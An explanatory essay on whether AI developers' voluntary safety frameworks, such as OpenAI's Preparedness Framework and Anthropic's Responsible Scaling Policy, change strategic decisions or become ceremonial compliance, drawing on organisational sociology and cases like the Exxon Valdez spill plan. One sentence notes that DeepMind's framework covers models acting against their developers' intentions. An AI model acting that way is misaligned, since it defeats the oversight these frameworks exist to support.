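# Do voluntary corporate safety commitments change strategy or become routine compliance?

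## Voluntary AI safety commitments and the ways they can affect a company

A voluntary AI safety commitment is a public promise about safety that a company makes without a law requiring it. Such promises became common among AI developers in 2023, and the most important ones are now in safety frameworks. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it tests its models for severe risks, what safeguards it requires and who decides. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

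People disagree about whether voluntary safety commitments change what a company does. Some think they constrain a company in advance, before the money and excitement of a launch make it harder to be cautious. Others think they are paperwork, and that the company writes down what it already meant to do, assigns someone to fill in the forms, and releases the model on schedule. Either view could be true of a given company, and which one is true could change from one year to the next.

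### What a safety framework contains

The research non-profit METR proposed the idea of frontier AI safety policies in 2023 and compared the twelve it could find at the end of 2025. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) divides them into nine parts, though not every company's policy has all nine.

| Part of the framework | Companies that include it (of 12) |
|---|---|
| Capability thresholds: levels of dangerous ability at which the company must strengthen its safeguards | 9 |
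| Protection of the model's weights, the files that make up the trained model, against theft | 11 |
| Safeguards on the model in use, such as filters on harmful answers | 12 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests designed to bring out a model's full ability | 7 |
| A timetable for testing | 9 |
| Oversight, inside or outside the company | 12 |
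| A procedure for updating the policy | 12 |

All twelve companies have a procedure for changing their policy. Fewer have each of the two kinds of halting condition, though only Cohere, a Canadian developer, has neither. A tick in the table shows only that the policy contains a relevant passage. For example, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, gets a tick for thresholds, but its policy says that it "may utilize" the thresholds and procedures in it.

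Most of the companies worry that a model could help people make biological weapons, help them carry out cyberattacks, or automate AI research itself. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, also covers harmful manipulation and models that act against their developers' intentions. Cohere's list includes malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs, which are serious harms but not the mass-casualty events that concern OpenAI. OpenAI puts a risk on its main list only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existing tools allow, and either immediate or impossible to undo. In 2025 it dropped political persuasion from the framework, saying that persuasion did not fit there and that it would address the risk through other policies.

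### One commitment, from test to release

OpenAI's promise about biological weapons is an example of an if-then commitment, a promise of the form "if a model can do X, we will have safeguard Y in place or stop". The details here come from the April 2025 version.

OpenAI's commitment applies if a model reaches a capability threshold that the company labels High. A model reaches this threshold when it can give a novice, meaning anyone with basic technical training in a relevant field, enough help to create a known biological or chemical threat. The help must go meaningfully beyond what the same person could have had from the tools of 2021. OpenAI must then protect the model with security controls that meet a High standard, and it must have safeguards against misuse that also meet a High standard before it lets outsiders use the model.

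To find out whether the "if" condition is met, OpenAI's staff run automated tests on every model the policy covers. They use a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, since a determined attacker would find ways around refusals. The biological tests cover five stages of creating a weapon, from the idea to the release of the agent, and include tasks such as troubleshooting laboratory work. For each automated test, OpenAI has set in advance a score that signals possible danger. Staff report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI's own leaders. The group can decide that the model has crossed the threshold, decide that it has not, or ask for deeper study, for instance by outside experts or in a working laboratory.

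If the model has crossed the threshold, staff write another report listing the ways the harm could occur, the safeguard against each, the evidence that each safeguard works and the remaining risk. The group then recommends releasing the model, testing the safeguards further or adding to them. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision and may reject the recommendation, while a board committee oversees the process. With a major release, the company publishes the scope and results of its tests, its reasons for releasing the model and the safeguards in place, redacting what it thinks necessary.

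The level above High is Critical, which a model reaches if, among other things, it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new biological threat. OpenAI promises that it will then halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. But if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, provided that it says so publicly, judges that the overall risk does not meaningfully rise, and stays more protective than the other company.

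Other large developers use similar logic. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, describes two thresholds in its report *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*. The company first asks whether the model could enable extreme harm without extra safeguards. If it could, the company then asks whether the model with those safeguards is safe enough to release or train further. Both answers require judgement, and in OpenAI's procedure the people who make those judgements work for the company that wants to release the model.

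These procedures do get used. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in a coming model called Astra and was pausing some internal work on it. Eleven days later, the company said it was rewriting the framework, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

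### From promises to test to promises to stop

The industry's earliest joint promises were much looser. In July 2023 President Biden brought Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI to the White House, and they agreed to eight commitments. The White House published these as *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). They were to last until regulation on the same subjects took effect. The companies promised to have insiders and outsiders attack their models to find weaknesses, share information about risks, protect unreleased weights, reward people who report flaws, develop ways to mark AI-generated images and audio, publish reports on what their models can and cannot do, and research risks to society. They also promised to build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change, which they presumably planned to do anyway. That September the White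 House announced eight more signatories in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

None of the eight commitments requires a company to act on what its tests find. A developer could discover something alarming, report it as promised, and still release the model immediately.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, closed that gap for itself in September 2023 with its first Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, each with its own required safeguards, and models that passed certain levels of ability would need stricter ones. Anthropic spelled out the lower levels but left the higher ones largely undefined because it did not yet know what such models would be like. Anthropic (2026) later gave several reasons for writing the policy. One was to set off a "race to the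 top" in which other companies would adopt similar policies. Another was to create what the company calls a forcing function, a requirement that makes an organisation finish work it would otherwise have postponed. If a model cannot launch until a safeguard works, the people who want to launch it have a reason to care about the safeguard.

Other companies did follow. Six companies set out safety policies for Britain's AI safety summit that November, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. On 18 December, OpenAI (2023) introduced the first version of its Preparedness Framework, a beta. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

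A few days later, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to do likewise. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records their promise to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France in early 2025. Each company would name the thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable, explain how it would keep risks below them, assign people and resources to the job, and be open about how it was carrying out the promise. They also agreed, in the extreme, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". That promise is far stronger than any on the White House list, but the companies choose their own thresholds and assess for themselves whether the remaining risk is below them.

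Four more companies joined later, bringing the total to twenty. Twelve of them had published frameworks by December 2025, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that the number had more than doubled within the year. METR's list *Frontier AI Safety Policies* shows no published framework for six signatories, among them the French developer Mistral AI and China's Zhipu AI. The other two signatories are IBM, which summarised its existing practices, and Samsung, which published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Companies have since revised their policies, in some cases heavily, and California, New York and the European Union have begun to require parts of the practice by law.

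### Four things a commitment can change

Whether a voluntary safety commitment matters depends largely on how it affects a company's strategic decisions: what it builds, when it trains or releases a model, who gets access, and how it divides money, computing power and staff. Routine compliance means meeting a commitment through procedures and reports while making the same strategic decisions the company would have made anyway. Strategic decisions are only one of four levels at which a commitment can have an effect, and it is easy to mistake a change at one level for a change at another.

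- **Documents.** The developer publishes a framework and adds a chapter on biological risk to its system card, the report that accompanies each new model. The chapter describes tests its staff were already running.
- **Working practice.** The developer hires six biologists, who now spend two weeks with every new model. Each model still goes out on the planned date to the planned customers.
- **Strategic decisions.** The biologists find that a model can coach a beginner through a dangerous procedure. The developer holds the launch for seven weeks while engineers build a filter, and a rival gets to market first.
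- **The risk itself.** The filter turns away someone who wanted to make a toxin, and he finds no other way to get the help he needed.

Documents are by far the easiest of these effects to see from outside a company. In *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, tried to assess whether companies had put their documents into practice. For some companies, it could report only that they had published a framework and that the extent of implementation was unclear. When it rated a framework as substantially implemented, it relied on the company's own answers to a survey.

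An effect at one level does not guarantee an effect at the next. The seven-week delay does not reduce the risk if the would-be poisoner can download an equally capable model elsewhere. Better security for a model's weights is a change in working practice that need not affect any launch date, but it might still prevent the worst theft in the company's history. Whether a company has delayed a release is therefore weaker evidence about the value of its commitments than it seems.

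The word "routine" can also mislead, because an ordinary procedure can still stop a launch. Pilots run through the same checklist before every flight, nearly always with the same result, but it occasionally keeps an aircraft on the ground. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model can move from research to use by its own staff, and another before public release. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it describes these reviews as part of its normal process and reports holding back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, that needed more time to meet its standards. Such reviews are routine in the everyday sense, but they would be routine compliance only if the company would have made the same decisions without them.

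A safety gate that has never blocked a launch may still be useful. The engineers may have known about it and had the safeguards ready in time, which is what the gate is meant to make them do. Or perhaps nobody would dare to use it to block a launch. The two cases look the same from outside the company, because every launch goes ahead.

### Did conduct change, and did the commitment change it?

Asking whether a commitment matters therefore means asking whether the company behaved differently after making it, and whether it did so because of the commitment. The answer to the second question depends on what the company would have done without the commitment.

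Even a company's conduct can be hard to judge against its commitments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a study of twelve companies' policies, found the commitments so vague that it was difficult to predict from them what a company would decide, or to determine afterwards whether it had kept its word.

It is harder still to tell whether a policy caused a change. Anthropic reports that it developed stronger safeguards because of its policy. To comply with its third safety level, it built classifiers, programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers, to block material useful for chemical and biological weapons. It switched on that level's protections in May 2025. But a company might build such classifiers for other reasons, such as fear of a scandal or lawsuit, pressure from customers, laws it expects, or staff who were worried about biological weapons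 long before the policy existed. Anthropic knows more than any outsider about which reasons mattered most, but it also has an interest in crediting its policy.

A commitment can affect a company even if the company's behavior stays the same. For example, a developer might keep testing each model for three weeks after signing a commitment, as it did before, while competitors under pressure to ship cut their testing to three days. If the commitment kept the developer's managers from following the competition, it had a large effect, but a comparison of the developer's testing before and after signing would miss it.

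## Why organisations adopt policies without changing their work

Since the 1970s, long before AI safety frameworks existed, sociologists have asked why schools, hospitals, employers and government agencies adopt policies that seem to make little difference to daily work. Most of their answers are pessimistic, but some researchers have watched an initially empty policy begin to change how people work.

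### Rules that organisations adopt because everyone expects them

The pessimistic tradition starts with *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977), which distinguished an organisation's formal structure from its day-to-day work. The formal structure consists of departments, job titles, programmes and written policies, and the goals that supposedly link them. Researchers who looked closely at organisations kept finding that staff broke the rules, managers didn't carry out their decisions, and inspections were too vague to control anything. These findings challenged the standard view that organisations have formal structures because they help people coordinate complicated work, and raised the question of why such structures were so widespread.

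Meyer and Rowan argue that much of an organisation's formal structure comes from outside it. People share ideas about how a responsible organisation behaves, such as having a safety department or putting up No Smoking signs, and laws, professions and public opinion reinforce those ideas. Meyer and Rowan call these ideas myths, meaning that people accept them without checking whether they work, though they may well be true. In one of their examples, a company employs economists whose analyses perhaps nobody reads or believes. The analyses still reassure investors, and if a plan fails, managers can use them to show that they made it prudently.

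Having the structures people expect makes an organisation look legitimate, which helps it get loans, donations and investment and protects it from awkward questions. It can face higher insurance premiums and lose lawsuits if it lacks them, because it looks negligent. Organisations therefore adopt these structures whether or not they improve the work, and those that do are more likely to survive.

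Staff who try to follow the rules run into difficulties. A general rule often fits a particular case badly, as when a government curriculum doesn't suit the pupils in a class. Following a rule can be wasteful, as when a bus company has to run a route with hardly any passengers. Rules from different sources also contradict each other. Meyer and Rowan consider four responses and find a problem with each. An organisation that refuses the rules loses the support that came with them. One that follows them rigidly and cuts itself off from outsiders soon disappoints the people it deals with. One that cynically admits that its structure doesn't fit its work destroys its own legitimacy. One that promises reform concedes that its present arrangements aren't good enough.

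Organisations instead decouple, which means they maintain a lasting gap between their formal policy and their work, or between the work and the goal it was meant to serve. Meyer and Rowan described the gap between policy and work. Managers keep the policy on display but don't make the work follow it. They leave the work to professionals and don't supervise it closely. They state goals vaguely, or as activities instead of results, so hospitals promise to treat patients but not to cure them. They avoid collecting data on results and turn inspections into ceremonies, while staff solve practical problems informally.

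Meyer and Rowan didn't think this separation of policy from work was a conspiracy. People inside the organisation assume that their colleagues are competent and mean well, and checking up on them would be an insult. Accreditors, trustees and government agencies accept credentials at face value, partly because that is easier than inspecting anything. Many staff work hard behind the scenes to make things turn out well. Meyer and Rowan call the resulting confidence "in no way fraudulent", and they take no position on whether such organisations serve society well or badly.

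They also didn't think every organisation adopts policies without changing its work. A lot depends on whether outsiders can judge what the organisation produces. Customers and governments can inspect a car, so a carmaker needs rules that actually govern how people build cars. It is much harder for outsiders to show that a high school graduate was poorly educated.

Customers can judge an AI developer's product, much as they can judge a carmaker's. They find out quickly whether a model writes good code, and they can leave if it doesn't. The developer's safety work is harder to judge, like a school's teaching, because nobody can observe the catastrophes it prevented. If Meyer and Rowan are right, a developer could be strict about the quality of its product while its safety policies remain ceremonial, perhaps with the same engineers working on both.

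Meyer and Rowan illustrated their theory with examples and proposed studies that could test it, but didn't carry them out. They predicted that organisations in the same industry would have similar formal structures but quite different practices. The AI safety frameworks that METR compared have many parts in common, but this is weak evidence that they are ceremonial, since companies also copy good ideas from each other.

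### Doing everything in the policy and missing the point

In the decades after 1977, governments, donors and the public increasingly wanted organisations to show that they did what their policies said, and it became harder to adopt a policy without following it. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, call this failure to follow a policy policy-practice decoupling. They argue that means-ends decoupling, in which people follow the policy but their work has little to do with the goal, is now more common and more consequential.

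An organisation can honestly keep a safety commitment without achieving the commitment's purpose. Suppose a developer promises to test every new model for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon. It hires good biologists, who put four hundred questions to each model and report the scores truthfully. An inspector would find that the developer's practice matches its policy perfectly. But if the hard part of making a weapon is a practical laboratory skill that no written question can test, the scores won't track the danger, and the developer will be wrong about which models are dangerous.

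A developer might not find out for a long time that its test for biological weapons risks is useless, because very few people try to make such weapons and years could pass without an incident that exposes the problem. When a school teaches reading badly, somebody will notice that its pupils can't read. In the meantime, the developer's conscientious staff will want to do better, and the easiest things to improve are those they can count. They might write more questions, add a second reviewer and publish a longer report.

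Bromley and Powell expect this to have visible effects on an organisation. Its internal structure grows more complicated, it keeps reforming itself, and it often diverts resources from its core goals. This makes an AI company hard to judge from outside, because you would expect a growing safety team, longer system cards and a new version of the framework every year both from a company that takes its promises more and more seriously and from one that has lost sight of what the work is for.

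Policy-practice decoupling is a gap between documents and working practice, two of the four levels at which a commitment can have an effect. Means-ends decoupling occurs at a later stage, when practice has changed but the risk hasn't. The company's strategic decisions may well change too. For example, the developer with the bad biology test could hold back a harmless model for two months because of a high score, and lose customers to a rival. Its commitment would have changed its strategy without making anyone safer.

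The two kinds of decoupling need different remedies. An outsider with access to the company's records can find out whether staff ran the tests, but finding out whether the tests measure danger requires research, such as studying whether beginners who use a high-scoring model do better in a laboratory. A company could pass even the most thorough audit of its conduct without anyone having done that research.

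### When a company's procedures become the legal standard

Meyer and Rowan mostly describe organisations as conforming to outside expectations, though they note that powerful organisations try to write their own procedures into society's rules. Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law at the University of California, Berkeley, spent much of her career studying how that happens, mainly by looking at what American employers did after the Civil Rights Act of 1964.

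The Act banned discrimination at work but left it unclear what employers had to do to comply, so they decided for themselves. They set up equal opportunity offices, wrote anti-harassment policies and created internal complaint procedures. Edelman calls these symbolic structures because they signal attention to the law. She didn't assume they were all empty, and some employees surely benefited from them. Symbolic compliance means adopting visible structures that signal obedience to a rule while doing little to achieve its purpose.

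Edelman argues that employers helped to define the law that was supposed to control them, a process she calls legal endogeneity. Personnel managers and lawyers recommended the new procedures to each other as protection against lawsuits. Enough employers adopted them that the procedures came to look like something any decent employer would have. Discrimination is hard to see from a courtroom, and many judges took the existence of a procedure as a sign of fairness.

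In *When organizations rule*, Edelman, Krieger and colleagues looked for this pattern in federal court opinions and found that judges increasingly deferred to employers' structures. They deferred most when the employee had little power and when the legal theory depended on features of the organisation that a judge couldn't observe directly. In 1998 the Supreme Court adopted part of this reasoning. In some harassment cases, an employer can now defend itself by showing that it took reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment, and that the employee unreasonably failed to use its complaints procedure.

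In *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015) analysed a representative sample of federal opinions from the first thirty-five years after the Act. They found that employers were much more likely to win when judges relied on the existence of a procedure without seriously examining it. A judge who didn't examine a procedure could not know whether it worked. The finding is a correlation, and employers with elaborate procedures may have had stronger cases to begin with. The sample also leaves out disputes that ended without a judge's opinion.

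AI companies wrote their safety frameworks before any law required them to, so a judge or regulator who wants to know what a careful developer does will find the industry's own documents already available. If they ask only whether a developer has a framework and followed it, even a weak framework becomes a good legal defence. They could also ask whether the framework was any good, but that would take more expertise and time.

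### Checking the records instead of the work

Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditing, an obvious response to these problems, has a weakness of its own. Auditors can't check every transaction at a large company, so they take samples and, to a great extent, check the company's own system of controls. They look at whether it has procedures for approving payments and whether the records show that staff used them.

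In the 1980s and 1990s, British governments extended the methods of financial auditing to hospitals, schools, universities and local councils. Unlike a payment, a good lesson or a well-judged diagnosis doesn't automatically produce a record, so someone has to create one. The organisation defines measures of its performance, staff collect the evidence, and the auditor examines it. Power concludes, in a passage quoted in Times Higher Education's *In checking, we trust*, that an organisation's efficiency is "not so much verified as constructed around the audit process itself".

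Power describes two ways auditing can go wrong. The first is decoupling, in which a special office produces records for the auditors and everyone else carries on as before. This wastes some money but leaves the work intact. In the second, which Power calls colonisation, staff organise their work around what an auditor can check. Nurses spend their time on forms, and academics write the papers that count in assessments. Not every change in working practice should be treated as a success, because a policy can change what people do for the worse.

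Either could plausibly happen in an AI company. Safety researchers might stop exploring strange behaviour that nobody has a test for, because the framework requires scores on existing tests. An outside assessor who confirms that staff ran all those tests learns something useful about the company's honesty, but doesn't learn whether the model is safe.

Power's book argues from examples and doesn't measure how often audits hollow out the work they examine. Maltby, in *There is no such thing as audit society*, disputes the diagnosis altogether, but grants that Power's phrases have become extraordinarily popular. Power later softened his position. In *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (2019), he explains why auditing keeps expanding, but also argues that it isn't inherently harmful and may add value. Financial audit is perhaps the best example of this. Auditors miss frauds,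 sometimes enormous ones, but few investors would prefer companies with no audited accounts.

### Promises that people later have to keep

All these writers treat a gap between words and deeds as a bad sign, or at least as a sign that the words aren't doing what they seem to do. In *CSR as Aspirational Talk* (2013), an article about corporate social responsibility, Lars Thøger Christensen, Mette Morsing and Ole Thyssen argue instead that improvement can begin with aspirational talk, which they define as announcing ideals and intentions that the organisation doesn't yet live up to.

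Talking can be a way of acting. When a chief executive announces that the company will never release a dangerous model, the announcement affects everyone who hears it, even if the executive is insincere. Employees can quote it in meetings, and journalists can ask about progress. People who care about the goal may apply for jobs at the company. Managers who had given the subject little thought have to work out what "dangerous" means, because someone is bound to ask.

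This argument implies that if critics punish every gap between promise and performance, the safest policy for a company is to promise only what it already does. Its promises will then give nobody anything to push for. In the AI industry, a rule that companies may promise only what they can already deliver would plausibly have forbidden Anthropic's first safety policy, which left its higher levels largely undefined.

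Meyer and Rowan also considered promises of reform, but thought them a poor solution because they discredit the organisation's present arrangements. Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen would agree that promises have this effect, but they think the discomfort is useful because people inside and outside the company can use it to demand change. *CSR as Aspirational Talk* makes a theoretical case that talk can lead to changes in practice, but it doesn't claim that this always happens or establish whether people actually demand change. A company that wants to delay action can use the same argument indefinitely by saying that it hasn't met its aspirations yet.

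Better evidence comes from studies of recoupling, in which people turn a ceremonial policy into a binding one. Tim Hallett spent two years observing an American elementary school for *The Myth Incarnate* (2010). The school was officially committed to accountability, but in practice teachers had run their classrooms as they saw fit. A new principal enforced the policy, monitoring teachers closely and expecting them to follow the rules. In the turmoil that followed, teachers who had been confident in their work no longer knew what was expected of them. They remembered the old days fondly, and some of them organised against her.

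In *From Ritual to Reality* (2010), András Tilcsik describes how a policy adopted for show slowly and quietly became real practice at a government agency in a post-communist country. The agency was under pressure to set budgets by explicit rules instead of by officials' discretion. Its leaders, who had made their careers under communism, disliked the idea, so they adopted the rules on paper and went on allocating money as before. To keep up the appearance of compliance, the agency hired people with the right training, and these newcomers believed in the rules. As the old guard left and the newcomers gained influence, the agency began to set its budgets by the rules.

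Each study covers one organisation, so they show that recoupling can happen but not how often. The school changed because one person with authority insisted on it, while the agency changed because people it had hired for appearances took the policy seriously. An AI company that hires biosecurity experts to impress regulators may change in the same way as the agency, since most such experts care about biosecurity. That depends on whether they gain the influence that Tilcsik's newcomers did.

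Recoupling doesn't necessarily improve results. The principal in Hallett's study closed the gap between policy and practice, but that alone doesn't mean the children learned more.

### When to expect an empty policy and when a real one

Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking it or muddling through?*, drew on 359 interviews with people inside and outside seventeen multinational companies. They found that companies under identical pressures decoupled policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Some managers were faking it. They knew more about the company's conduct than outsiders did and used that advantage when it suited them. Others were muddling through. Outsiders made incompatible demands, the managers disagreed about what the company should do, and a gap between policy and practice opened without anyone planning it.

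Four conditions come up repeatedly in this literature, and each suggests a prediction about AI developers that someone could check.

| Condition | Expect an empty policy if | Expect a real policy if | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside monitoring | Outsiders see only what the company publishes | Outsiders can examine tests and internal records, and publish what they find | Within one framework, compare the promises that outsiders can inspect with those that they can't |
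| Staff with a stake | The people in charge of the policy have no say over launches | People who believe in the policy can hold up a launch | See whether practice weakens after those people leave or lose authority |
| Cost of keeping the promise | Keeping it would mean losing a launch date or a large customer | Keeping it is cheap, or breaking it would cost more | Compare how often the company keeps expensive promises and cheap ones |
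| Clarity of the goal | Readers can't agree on what the promise requires | Independent readers agree on what would break it | Ask readers what the company must do before it decides, then compare |

The theorists disagree most about monitoring. Brandtner's *Decoupling Under Scrutiny* offers some evidence that it helps. It compared non-profits' answers to a survey about their management with five million words from non-profits' websites, and found that professional staff and regular evaluation prevented inconsistency between the two. However, both sources are the organisations' own accounts, so the study could test whether they matched but not whether they were true. Bromley and Powell would expect monitoring to close the gap between policy and practice but not the gap between practice and goal. Edelman would ask whether the monitor examines what the procedure does in practice or only checks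 that it exists. These views are compatible, and together they imply that outside access to an AI company should make its staff more likely to run the tests it promised, but should do little for safety unless someone also studies whether the tests work.

When a promise is easy to keep, keeping it shows little, because the company might have done the same without promising. Compliance is more informative when it requires a sacrifice, and the size of that sacrifice changes with competition. A developer with a comfortable lead loses little by holding a model back for a month, but the same delay could be ruinous when three rivals are about to launch. If a company keeps its word when it is ahead and finds reasons not to when it is behind, the commitment has little effect on its decisions.

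A promise can state clearly what staff must do without showing that doing it prevents harm. "Run these four hundred questions on every model" is clear, but it can easily lead to means-ends decoupling, where staff follow a policy that doesn't achieve its goal. "Do not release a dangerous model" states the right goal, but a company can almost always claim to have complied. Companies therefore need promises that specify the action, and separate evidence that the action serves the goal.

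The pessimists and the defenders of aspirational talk disagree most sharply about whether the gap between promise and practice will last. Meyer and Rowan describe decoupling as a stable solution, so they would expect the gap to persist. Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen think it can close, provided people keep pressing. Looking at a company once can't settle which view is right about it, since under either view there may be a gap today. But people who disagree about a company could pick one of its unmet promises, agree on what meeting it would involve, and set a date to look again.

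## How companies turn a grave risk into an ordinary business matter

From 2005 to 2015, management researchers Christopher Wright and Daniel Nyberg followed five large companies operating in Australia: a bank, a manufacturer, an insurer, a media company and an energy company. Each had publicly promoted its efforts on climate change, and each later retreated in much the same way. Wright and Nyberg used 70 interviews and 377 documents to work out how this happened. They published the research as *An Inconvenient Truth* (2017) and summarised it for general readers in *We can't rely on corporations to save us from climate change* (2018).

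### How five companies translated climate change

Wright and Nyberg describe how managers turn a problem that seems to require radical change into something the company already knows how to handle. They call this process translation and name its three stages framing, localizing and normalizing.

In the framing stage, senior executives decide what kind of problem climate change is. They associate it with ideas such as innovation, opportunity and leadership, and dissociate it from others, such as regulation, sacrifice, and doom and gloom. The global sustainability manager at one of the five companies, among the world's largest industrial conglomerates, said the company was "eliminating the false choice between great economics and the environment". The manager may well have believed this, and some products do make money and cut emissions. But executives who justify climate action by its profits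 have no argument for the measures that lose money.

Localizing means turning the general idea into things that people in the company do. Managers incorporate it into operations by saving energy and selling green products. They also make it commensurable by expressing it in units the company can compare with its other concerns. The five companies counted savings on energy bills, sales of green products and improvements in staff satisfaction, and used internal carbon prices. Finally, managers proselytize, which means they promote the cause to employees through culture-change programmes, and to customers, campaign groups and political parties.

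These measures helped managers make a business case, but several of them track how the climate programme benefits the company. Staff can become more satisfied and green products can sell well while the company's total emissions rise.

In the normalizing stage, executives scale back the climate programme. One way, which Wright and Nyberg call purification, is to end the compromise between the market and the environment by removing whatever doesn't serve shareholders. A new chief executive might announce a return to basics, for example. The other way is dilution, in which managers fold climate work into a broader and vaguer programme on "sustainability" or "resilience". The word "climate" gradually matters less, without the company having to announce that it has given up.

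The insurer is perhaps the most surprising of the five, because insurers pay for storm damage and so have a direct financial interest in the climate. Yet one of its senior managers called the company's climate work "a nice thing to have in good times" and explained that the company was going back to its core business because times had become hard.

Wright and Nyberg think criticism moves a company from one stage to the next. After the first grand statements, some people doubted the company's sincerity and others doubted that the plan would make money. Managers responded to these doubts by starting projects and measuring the benefits. The projects then drew fresh criticism from shareholders, politicians, journalists and other managers, and executives began to retreat. Falling profits, new chief executives and new opportunities in fossil fuels all made the retreat easier.

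This is a problem for the defenders of aspirational talk, who hope that critics will make a company live up to its promises. The five companies had many critics, but some of those critics wanted less climate action, and a company can also close the gap between promise and practice by promising less. Shareholders who want higher profits also have more power than environmental campaigners, because they can often replace the chief executive.

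### How much the Australian cases prove

Wright and Nyberg chose companies that had been unusually enthusiastic about addressing climate change. Many of the most enthusiastic companies in any year are likely to be less enthusiastic ten years later, even if nothing about business weakens commitments, because some will have started during a brief fashion or under an exceptional chief executive. A sample that included companies with modest early commitments might have found some that did more over time.

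Australia also introduced a carbon price in 2012 and repealed it in 2014, during the study. A company that cut emissions while it expected to pay for them, and stopped when the price disappeared, may have been responding to the price. Wright and Nyberg reasonably treat the political change as one of the pressures behind normalizing. But because all five companies were in one country, they can't separate its effect from those of the other pressures. Companies in a country where climate policy grew steadily stricter would make a better test. If they also went through all three stages, the process would look much more general.

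The most serious gap is the lack of a comparison group. Suppose a company with a climate programme cuts its emissions from 100 units to 80, then loses interest and lets them climb to 90. A similar company that never made a commitment stays at 100 throughout. Anyone who studied only the first company would see a failing programme, although it left emissions a tenth lower than they would have been without it. Interviews and company documents are good evidence of how managers talked and which projects they started or dropped, but they can't show what would have happened without the commitment.

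Wright and Nyberg convincingly describe how a commitment can fade in companies as different as a bank and a media company, but they don't estimate how often this happens. They conclude that governments should regulate fossil fuels because voluntary action won't be enough. They may be right, but their study doesn't compare voluntary action with regulation, and laws can also be repealed, as Australia's carbon price was.

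### Plans for an oil spill that nobody could have cleaned up

The Australian companies retreated from programmes that had existed, but the American sociologist Lee Clarke studied organisations whose promises were unworkable from the start. His best example is the plan for cleaning up after an oil tanker accident in Prince William Sound, Alaska.

On 24 March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez hit a reef in Alaska's Prince William Sound and spilled 260,000 barrels of oil (nearly 11 million gallons). Alyeska, which ran the Alaska pipeline and was owned by seven oil companies, was responsible for the immediate response. It had a 248-page contingency plan, but Clarke reports in *Organizational Foresight and the Exxon Oil Spill* that about two thirds of the plan consisted of maps and lists of equipment. Only two passages set out what would happen in a spill, one for 4,000 barrels and one for 200,000.

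| | Alyeska's scenario for 200,000 barrels | What happened in 1989 |
|---|---|---|
| Weather | Calm seas, at least two miles of visibility and winds of 5 knots | Calm at first, then winds of 70 miles per hour by the third day |
| Floating barriers to contain the oil | On site within five hours | The barge that carried them was unloaded, and reloading it delayed it by ten hours |
| Chemicals to disperse the oil | Arriving by aircraft, presumably within 9 to 17 hours | 4,000 gallons available, when the job needed nearly 500,000 |
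| Coordination | Every agency knows its role and messages get through | Nobody wanted to make important decisions on their own initiative |

Alyeska's planners assumed gentler winds for a large oil spill than for a small one. They also expected crews to recover half the oil at sea and another 15 per cent from the shore. Clarke later wrote in *Lee Clarke on the Disaster Response—or Lack Thereof—in the Gulf* that nobody had ever recovered even 20 per cent of a spill on open water. The planners had taken assumptions that worked for small spills in sheltered places and applied them to an enormous one.

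Clarke calls such plans fantasy documents. *Mission Improbable* (1999) gives a dozen or so examples, including the US Postal Service's plan for delivering mail after a nuclear war. When members of Congress examined that plan, they asked who would be left to write or read the letters. Clarke explains that organisations use these documents to persuade people that experts have a dangerous system under control. Guillén (2001), reviewing the book, thinks its main contribution is to show how the persuasion works. Managers compare a disaster that nobody understands with one they deal with regularly, such as a snowstorm, which makes the unknown danger look like an acceptable risk.

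Clarke thinks greed influenced Alyeska's spill plan, but he doesn't think it explains enough, since everyone else accepted the plan too. State regulators had insisted that Alyeska include a large spill, over the company's objections, and then approved the two pages it wrote. When the Coast Guard vice-admiral who later oversaw the cleanup heard about the accident, he said, "That's impossible." Twelve years without a catastrophe had convinced people that the system was safe. Clarke calls their habit of noticing good news and filtering out bad news the "disqualification heuristic."

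Some people involved in the response thought the strategy was sound but Alyeska had carried it out badly. The sea stayed calm for the first two days, and a faster crew might have contained much of the oil. Clarke doubts this because so little dispersant was available and the slick was too large for any existing equipment. But local fishermen saved an important salmon hatchery, Sawmill Bay, by pooling their money to buy barriers from as far away as Japan. A plan to protect a few valuable places might have worked, even though the promise to recover most of the oil was hopeless.

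Guillén's main criticism is that Clarke wavers about whether a fantasy document does nothing or makes things worse. In some places Clarke suggests that the organisation carries on as before, and elsewhere he argues that people become less vigilant because they believe in the plan. Guillén suspects the second view is correct, but wanted better evidence. There is a little from Alaska, where Alyeska once had a team that worked only on preparing for spills, but gave its members other primary duties in the early 1980s. Clarke blames that decision on growing confidence in the system, but the plan was only one possible source of that confidence, and years of luck were another.

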